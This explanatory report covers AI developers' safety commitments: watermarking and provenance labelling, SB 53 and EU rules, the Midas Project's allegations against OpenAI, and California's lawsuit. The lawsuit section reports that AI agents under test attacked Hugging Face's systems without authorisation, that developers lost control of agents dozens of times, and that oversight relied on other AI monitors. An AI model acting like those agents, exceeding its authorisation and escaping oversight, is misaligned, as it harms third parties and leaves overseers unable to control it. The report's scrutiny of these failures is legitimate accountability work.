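A screenshot copies the pixels, so a strong watermark can survive it. Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make important attacks difficult and expensive. Attackers may also try to forge the watermark, such as by adding it to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss the photograph as fake.

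### How signed metadata works

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and the camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, developed a signed form called Content Credentials. As C2PA explains the process, it works like this:

1. The software that creates a file writes statements about it, for example that an AI system generated the picture.
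2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. It usually stores the signed record inside the file.
5. Another program later uses the matching public key to check the signature, and recalculates the hash to see whether the content has changed.

A valid signature on a provenance record shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. A reader who trusts OpenAI to label its own videos can rely on a record OpenAI signed, but a record from an unknown signer proves little.

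Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot is a new file, so it contains none of the original's metadata. Many programs also drop the metadata when they re-encode a file, and social media platforms often strip it from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Viewers cannot tell the resulting file from one that never had signed metadata.

C2PA acknowledges this weakness and recommends combining the two methods. A watermark can point to an online copy of the signed record, so software can find the record even after someone has removed it from the file. This works only if the developer kept a copy and the platform looks for it.

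### Which generators mark their images

A social media user will see a label on an AI-made video only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives sharing, the platform reads the mark, and the platform displays a label. Even if each of these four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of videos would be labelled.

Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen White House signatories an average of 92 per cent for the watermarking and provenance commitment, the highest of the eight commitments. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to watermark. The eight that made such models averaged about 84 per cent, although Apple scored zero. Wang and colleagues based these scores on the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024, not on tests of their products.

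Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators, including chatbots, phone apps and free models on the website Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and for any watermark they had a tool to detect.

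The study found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the 50 generators (38 per cent), though five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, the most common method, and eight used invisible watermarks. Only four generators (8 per cent) automatically added a visible label to the fake photograph. Another five had visible labels that users could switch on or off, or avoid by paying.

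Most of the 50 generators did not mark their images, but this is not evidence that most of the companies broke a promise, because most had never made one. The generators from Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, which all signed the White House commitments, did mark their images. The number found to mark images may be slightly low, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect secret watermarks and may have lost some metadata when they saved images from systems without a download button.

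Watermarks were often missing when one company used another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs add watermarks in some of their own systems, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found none in many apps built on their models. On Hugging Face, only two of the ten systems they tested produced watermarked images. Other companies can therefore use a developer's model to make unmarked images even if the developer marks everything made on its own website.

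OpenAI's video generator Sora has a similar gap. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), OpenAI adds Content Credentials, a visible logo and an invisible marker to videos made in the Sora app. The version for software developers adds neither the logo nor the Content Credentials. The Post did not report whether it adds the invisible marker. If it doesn't, OpenAI has probably breached the White House commitment, which covers "any" publicly available system within its scope.

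### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora in October 2025 and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials. They then uploaded it to eight social media platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials in the video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that users had to click to read. The description called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

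The Post tested only one video, so its result does not show how often each platform fails. A platform may also read the credentials before stripping them. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms use the data internally without displaying it. Internal use does not help users who see no label, and nobody can check the origin of a downloaded copy that has lost its credentials.

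Indicator's larger test had similar results. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve over time.

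Platforms' labelling of AI content later improved somewhat. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, published after the October audit and before the new labelling laws took effect. Its reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

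Whether these failures broke a promise depends on the platform:

- **TikTok and LinkedIn** said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Neither labelled the Post's video, so both fell short of that promise, though LinkedIn did much better in Indicator's second test.
- **Meta** had said only that it would label images, so the Post's video did not test its promise. Indicator's test of Instagram did, and a rate of 14 per cent two years after the announcement is a serious shortfall.
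- **Pinterest** made a similar promise about images in April 2025 and has mostly kept it, though about a third of the AI content in the second test still had no label.

In its second test, Indicator also found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos made on its meta.ai website, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. This does not necessarily breach the White House commitment, because Meta says it uses an invisible watermark, which the commitment allows instead. But Rijsbosch and colleagues could not test for that watermark because Meta had not released a detector.

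David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI labels, told Indicator that its findings confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a fair description of Instagram's results but too harsh on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which labelled two-thirds of the content though no law required it.

### Who gets to use the detectors

The White House signatories had promised to develop tools that would let people check a video themselves when they see no label. OpenAI says it has one that recognises Sora videos "with high accuracy", but only its staff could use it when the Post wrote about it in October 2025. The Post also reported that Google's SynthID detector was not available to the public, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had used a Google tool to check Google's images for the watermark.

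Keeping the detector private is at least a shortfall, although OpenAI can argue that it promised to "develop" one, not to release it. In the heading of the same commitment, OpenAI promised mechanisms that "enable users to understand" whether AI made something, and a detector can't do that for users who have no access to it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker with unlimited access to a detector could keep altering a video until the detector no longer flagged it. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many checks a detector runs per second, which would slow such attacks while still letting ordinary people check a suspicious video.

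Some people without a detector ask a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated, and the answer can mislead them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, showed Sora videos to three chatbots. When the videos had a visible watermark, xAI's Grok failed to identify 30 per cent of them as AI-generated and OpenAI's own ChatGPT missed 7.5 per cent, according to The Decoder. Google's Gemini identified them all. Grok attributed one fake clip to "Sora News", a non-existent news organisation. The chatbots rarely warned users that they could not reliably detect AI content, and ChatGPT did so in only 2.5 per cent of tests.

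### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI also developed a watermark for ChatGPT's writing. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. A text watermark uses a secret rule to slightly change how the model chooses among them. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that uses the same rule can find the pattern if the passage is long enough.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark that was very accurate on long passages, but had not released it. In a company survey, a sizeable minority of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it watermarked their text and a competitor's did not, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the watermark back.

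OpenAI's other stated reasons were that people could defeat the watermark, for example by having another model reword the text, and that it might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, because rewording changes the word choices that contain the pattern, and a teacher who finds a watermark cannot tell whether a student asked ChatGPT to write an essay or only to correct the grammar. But the watermark could still have caught people who copied ChatGPT's answers unchanged, and OpenAI could have offered it to schools with a warning about its limits.

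OpenAI did not break the White House commitment by withholding its text watermark, because the commitment does not cover text. Nor did it fall short of the commitment's stated purpose, which was to help people recognise audio and visual content. The case shows how much the commitment left out, though critics can fairly say that OpenAI put its own interests ahead of teachers'.

### The laws that now require marking

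Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, and that companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Systems released under open-source licences are not exempt.

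In 2026, the EU delayed one of these duties, Article 50(2). Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply, while newer systems must comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me?*. The European Commission issued a voluntary code to help companies comply, which it announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

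California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the White House promise. It covers images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review notes. California postponed its start from January to August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Providers of generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users must now embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

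| Date | Law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks from newly released systems |
| 2 August 2026 | EU, Article 50(4) | Disclosure of deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Hidden marks, optional visible labels and free detectors from large providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks from older systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Duties for large online platforms and for websites that host AI models |
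| 1 January 2028 | California | Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

The 2027 duties cover the steps at which the Post's video lost its credentials and most platforms failed to label it. The *California AI Transparency Act* requires large platforms to detect provenance data, and the Post reports that they must make the information "conspicuously available" to users. Article 50 applies to companies that provide or deploy AI systems, so a platform that only hosts someone else's video does not have to mark it.

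TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A single continuing violation would therefore cost about $1.8 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The article also describes a then-pending bill that would rewrite parts of the act, so the later duties could still change.

The White House signatories meant their commitments to last until regulation replaced them. They have a much better case that the marking promise has expired than that the promise to publish safety reports has, because California's law includes most of what the marking promise required and demands more on detectors. But the law applies in only one state and exempts smaller generators, so a signatory that stopped marking images elsewhere could not safely assume that the promise had lapsed.

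## Consequences for developers

The laws on marking AI content apply to companies whether or not they promised to mark it. California's SB 53 instead makes a developer's own safety framework binding. Since January 2026, the state has been able to seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its framework. Critics have accused OpenAI of doing this several times, and in November the state sued the company, though mainly under older laws.

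### How SB 53 works

SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every covered developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

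The law covers catastrophic risk, defined in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law lets each company choose its own danger thresholds, but the company's framework must describe how it sets them, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

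SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and to describe how far outsiders took part. Google could not have waited until August 2025 to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro if these rules had applied. Calling the model "experimental" would not have helped much either, because SB 53 treats a model as deployed once third parties can use it. The law makes an exception when their access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but that would be hard to apply to hundreds of millions of free users.

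A company has thirty days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it does not have to give advance notice. It could therefore weaken a rule just before a release and explain the change afterwards.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

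Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a violation can do no more than publish its evidence and hope that he acts. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report violations to him, and the law forbids companies from punishing them for doing so.

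### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated "High" for cybersecurity.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It cited its statement in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

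The framework's list of safeguards does not contain that condition. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the modified version with a justification, but OpenAI added the condition in a sentence of one model's safety report. OpenAI could reply that it was explaining a rule, not changing it. The law does not specify who decides what an unclear framework means, so a court would probably have to.

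OpenAI did introduce other safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitored traffic for signs of cyberattacks and sent risky requests to a weaker model. These measures protect against misuse by customers, whereas the disputed safeguards are for a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

In the safety report, OpenAI described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead readers into thinking it meant all of them. But OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the same report, so it would have a decent good-faith defence if accused of making a false statement. Its statement that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold is a weaker defence, because OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High. Fortune reported in July that experts were again questioning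 whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project published a further analysis in September, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. This time it relied on a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet the law's requirements. According to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI wrote in it that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

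- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system.

It would then assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, with different precautions for each tier. OpenAI has released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since then, and none of their safety reports mentions the tiers.

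OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices met particular legal requirements.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and weapons, since the Preparedness Framework covers both, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical". A reader can learn roughly as much from that rating as from a tier. The answer does not work for loss of control, because the framework contains no assessment of that risk, as the Midas Project pointed out. OpenAI has a similar problem with manipulation, because it removed persuasion, the closest category, from the framework in April 2025.

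OpenAI could also say that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them, and that it may have assigned them privately. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. OpenAI therefore seems either to have assessed Astra for loss of control and left the result out of its report, or to have broken its framework by not assessing it. Unless another passage in the framework excuses the omission, this allegation is stronger than February's because it does not depend on interpreting an ambiguous sentence.

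Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies to choose their rules, and that they only have to follow them. That makes a detailed framework legally riskier than a vague one. OpenAI exposed itself to the September charge by promising twelve possible ratings that anyone could check for. A company that wrote only that it "considers" loss of control would be much harder to accuse.

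Attorney General Rob Bonta does not seem to have publicly ruled on any of these allegations. On 30 September his office said it was investigating the July incident at Hugging Face and monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### California's lawsuit

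In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November. It was the first lawsuit by a state over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims by the state. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested models. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighed its social value.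 The state could win the nuisance claim even if OpenAI had made no promises or other statements about safety.

The misleading-practices claim depends on a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, "under strict control and with constant oversight". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks before the July attack and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents OpenAI itself disclosed, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

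The state's complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments is weaker than it sounds, because some safety tests require this, as OpenAI openly says in its Preparedness Framework. Removing the protections makes it more important to contain and monitor the model, and the state has better evidence on this point. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

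OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised hacking by their own systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups including METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But if OpenAI told the public it had constant oversight when it did not, the statement was misleading regardless of how its competitors behaved.

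Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and says it answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. A judge could settle this fairly easily by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

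The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because violating it might count as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 prohibits if the policy is a company's safety framework.

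Bonta had good reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 only allows fines when a company breaks its framework, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its testing and give up any profits from unfair practices. SB 53's ban on false statements is also limited to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but the Unfair Competition Law covers ordinary claims about careful testing.

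The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, they could owe far more.

### How a voluntary statement becomes evidence

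No law required OpenAI to tell the public how carefully it supervised its experiments. It can still face penalties under consumer protection law if the state shows that its statement was false or misleading. The state doesn't have to identify anyone to whom OpenAI made a promise.

Statements of fact carry more legal risk for a company than promises do. A claim such as "We monitor our models constantly" is misleading if it was untrue when published, while a promise such as "We will publish test results" is misleading only if the company never intended to keep it, or kept repeating it after it had stopped publishing results. A company that sincerely promises to pause and openly changes its mind three years later, as Anthropic did, has probably not deceived anyone. The vague wording of many AI pledges further protects companies, since it is hard to prove that a company was not "working toward"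 something.

A company that deletes a misleading assurance from its website can still be liable to people who relied on it earlier, and an archived copy of the page can prove what the company said. OpenAI's lawyers might conclude that the company should describe its safety work less often or in vaguer terms. SB 53 limits that response for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and test results.

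Plaintiffs can use companies' warnings as evidence, as well as their assurances. Four days before the state's lawsuit, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives and company researchers on the danger of AI to argue that the developers know they cannot control their systems. For example, it quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying there is about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

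If courts punish a company for warning the public about its product, as safety advocates have asked it to, there is a risk that others will keep quiet. But the groups' argument is fair where a company warned of a particular danger and then did little about it.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. The demands are part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and does not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

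The FTC can act against deceptive statements in much the same way as California, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company later violates it, so even a successful case might not produce a fine for years.

### Sanctions outside the courts

As of December 2026, no developer seems to have paid a fine for breaking a safety commitment, under SB 53 or any other law. California's case against OpenAI had just begun, and the separate suits over harm to ChatGPT users, including eight by states, mostly concern the product's design. The consequences so far have come mainly from publicity and from people the companies depend on. The table gives the clearest example of each kind.

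| Source of pressure | What happened | What the developer did next | Did the pressure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Reuters asked Meta about its chatbot rules | Removed the passages on romantic talk with children | Almost certainly |
| Lawmakers' letters | 60 UK lawmakers wrote to Google | Told TIME which outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 | Probably |
| Resignations | Jan Leike left OpenAI and criticised its safety culture | Promised more time for testing, then reportedly allowed less | Unclear, and the change did not last |
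| Customers | Some ChatGPT users said they would use a watermarked version less | Did not release its text watermark | Probably in part |
| Investors | Investors and employees objected to an explicit chatbot | Suspended the plan | Probably, though it had made no promise on this |
| Regulators' approval | California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring | Appointed a director who sits only on its nonprofit's board | Yes |

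Press coverage works best when a company can fix the problem quickly and cheaply. Meta, for example, could delete a few passages in a day. Coverage has been less successful in getting companies to spend more time on testing, which delays a launch. Publicity may also have made OpenAI more open about incidents. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published disclosure rules that favour openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny played a part, but OpenAI was also under investigation by then.

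The effect of official letters is harder to assess because companies often face several kinds of pressure at once. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. OpenAI had announced parental controls two days earlier, so the letter did not cause them. The announcement also followed a lawsuit by a dead teenager's parents, and the officials had met OpenAI's lawyers that week (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). After the July 2026 attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No specific change at OpenAI has been traced to that demand.

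The two attorneys general had much more power over OpenAI's restructuring, because they could have delayed or blocked it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California that required its nonprofit to add, within a year, a director who did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are not on the company's board. Even so, it is the clearest case of pressure changing what a developer did, and the pressure came from a written condition with a deadline that officials had the power to enforce.

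Resignations signal to the public that something may be wrong, but they also remove the people most likely to object inside the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, during which several safety leaders left. There is no sign that their departures slowed the dissolutions. Instead of resigning, such employees can now keep their jobs and take their evidence to the attorney general under SB 53, though many may still be reluctant to do so. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

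Customers have mostly not punished developers for weakening their promises, and Anthropic was gaining users quickly when it dropped its promise to pause. The harshest customer response came when the US government cancelled its contract with Anthropic, which had kept its limits in that case.

Investors have also kept funding AI developers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors may become more demanding as these companies sell shares to the public, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. Anthropic has already warned in its share-offering documents, as quoted by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the insurance industry could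 cover. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look closely at OpenAI before its planned share offering, but their letter concerns Sam Altman's business dealings, not the company's safety promises.

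## How the cases compare, and how developers explained them

The table applies the six questions for identifying a breach to the main cases. "Unproven" means the public evidence does not settle whether the developer broke its promise.

| Developer and promise | How specific | Verdict | Delay before a cure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: test GPT-4o before release | No minimum time | Shortfall | Not cured; later tests were reportedly shorter | A week was enough |
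| Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI: give UK AISI early access | No published text | Unproven | OpenAI gave early access to some later models | Hard to do; Meta follows only US rules |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No deadline | Shortfall | 34 days | The release was "experimental" |
| Google: disclose any government role in testing it | Clear duty, no deadline | Breach | Five months | Google was fulfilling its commitments |
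| xAI, Zhipu and others: publish a safety framework | Fixed date | Breach | Six months for xAI; Zhipu had none by June 2026 | None |
| OpenAI: report on GPT-4.1 | Depends on "frontier" | Unproven | No report | Not a frontier model |
| Google: evaluate major updates such as Deep Think | Depends on "material increase" | Unproven | Unknown | Old tests applied; later, new tests done |
| OpenAI: ban military use | Clear | Withdrawal | Not applicable | Readability; later, national security work |
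| Google: build no weapons | Clear | Withdrawal | Not applicable | Democracies should lead in AI |
| Anthropic: not advance the frontier | Private conversations only | Unproven | Not applicable | Never a commitment |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 in advance | Clear trigger | Withdrawal | Five months until it gave notice | The text was outdated |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Clear trigger, with an escape clause | Withdrawal | Not applicable | Competitors would not stop |
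| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Clear list | Unproven, but a breach on the natural reading | Unknown | Safeguards not required for this model |
| Meta: combat exploitative content | Broad | Probable breach | Changed its rules once Reuters asked | An error |
| X: be open about election fakes | Vague | Shortfall | Not cured | None |
| Meta: label AI-made images | Clear duty, no target | Shortfall | Incomplete after two years | Labelling will improve |
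| OpenAI: give outside evaluators employee-like access | No deadline | Shortfall | Partial access after nine weeks | No standards exist yet |

In the last case, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's level of access. On 16 November OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such work and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time".

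### Six types of explanation

Most of the explanations fall into six types:

- The company kept the promise on its proper reading, as OpenAI said about GPT-5.3-Codex.
- The model fell outside the promise, as Google said of the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- A newer text had replaced the promise, as Anthropic said about defining ASL-4.
- The promise proved impractical, as Anthropic's Jack Clark said of testing by UK AISI before release.
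- Competitors or the national interest made the promise unwise, as Anthropic said of its promise to pause.
- The company did the work but did not publish it, as Google eventually said about Deep Think.

A few explanations fit none of these. Meta called its chatbot rules an error, and OpenAI blamed a bug for the sexual text sent to minors' accounts, so neither company defended what had happened.

To judge an explanation, a reader needs to know which facts would have to be true for it to excuse the conduct, and whether outsiders can check them. It also matters whether the company gave the explanation before anyone complained, because a reason invented afterwards may still be good but cannot have guided the decision.

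### Explanations that deny a breach

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex is that its framework required the disputed safeguards only for models able to work alone for long periods, and that this model could not. The framework is public, and its list of safeguards contains no such condition. The second claim is harder to check, because OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that it had no robust test of this ability. The evidence in the report is mixed. The US government's testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the security firm Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

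In the same report, OpenAI wrote that it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate protection against the risks of internal deployment. If the critics are reading the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting the breach. However, it published its own reading of the framework when it released the model, before the Midas Project complained.

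OpenAI could not easily use the same explanation after the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the models involved had reportedly operated independently for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, also asked about a more serious promise in OpenAI's framework, to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached that level, only that it was conducting a review.

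Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI claimed its embedded assessors fulfilled the White House Accord, a later voluntary agreement, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the claim about the Accord plausible. But the Accord is weaker than Altman's pledge, so fulfilling it does not mean OpenAI kept the pledge.

It is usually easier to check whether a model fell outside a promise. The Seoul text has no exception for experimental models, and Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to every free user. Google gave the model's experimental status as its reason nine days after the release, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. OpenAI has a better case over GPT-4.1, since the commitments cover only frontier models. According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.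 CyberScoop reported that a researcher at the security firm SplxAI was less convinced, because OpenAI's marketing repeatedly compared GPT-4.1 with its predecessor. Those comparisons suggest that GPT-4.1 was a significant release, but not necessarily that it was one of the best models available.

A company can say that a newer text replaced a promise only if it made the change before the duty arose. Outsiders can check this using dated copies. On the available evidence, Anthropic made its change in time, though it gave notice late. OpenAI was more open in August 2026, when it acknowledged that its framework was out of date and announced a rewrite, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The old framework still applied until OpenAI replaced it.

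This explanation is harder to assess when a company has two frameworks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with SB 53, so the law does not cover its fuller policy. OpenAI also has two frameworks. When the Midas Project accused it of breaking the one written for SB 53, OpenAI pointed to its work under the other.

A company's claim that it did the work privately is the hardest for outsiders to check, because only the company has the records showing whether the tests took place before release and produced acceptable results. Google mentioned its additional tests of Deep Think only when the Midas Project asked a second time. Even if such a claim is true, it doesn't excuse a company that had promised to publish.

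Embedded assessors could confirm some of these claims without publishing sensitive details. But according to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

### Explanations that justify a departure

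Impracticality is a good excuse for breaking a promise only if the company made a serious attempt to keep it and could not have foreseen the difficulty. Clark gave his explanation after Politico had asked about access, when Google DeepMind was already letting UK AISI test models. OpenAI later gave both the British and American institutes early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The obstacles in 2024 may have been real, but companies could evidently overcome them.

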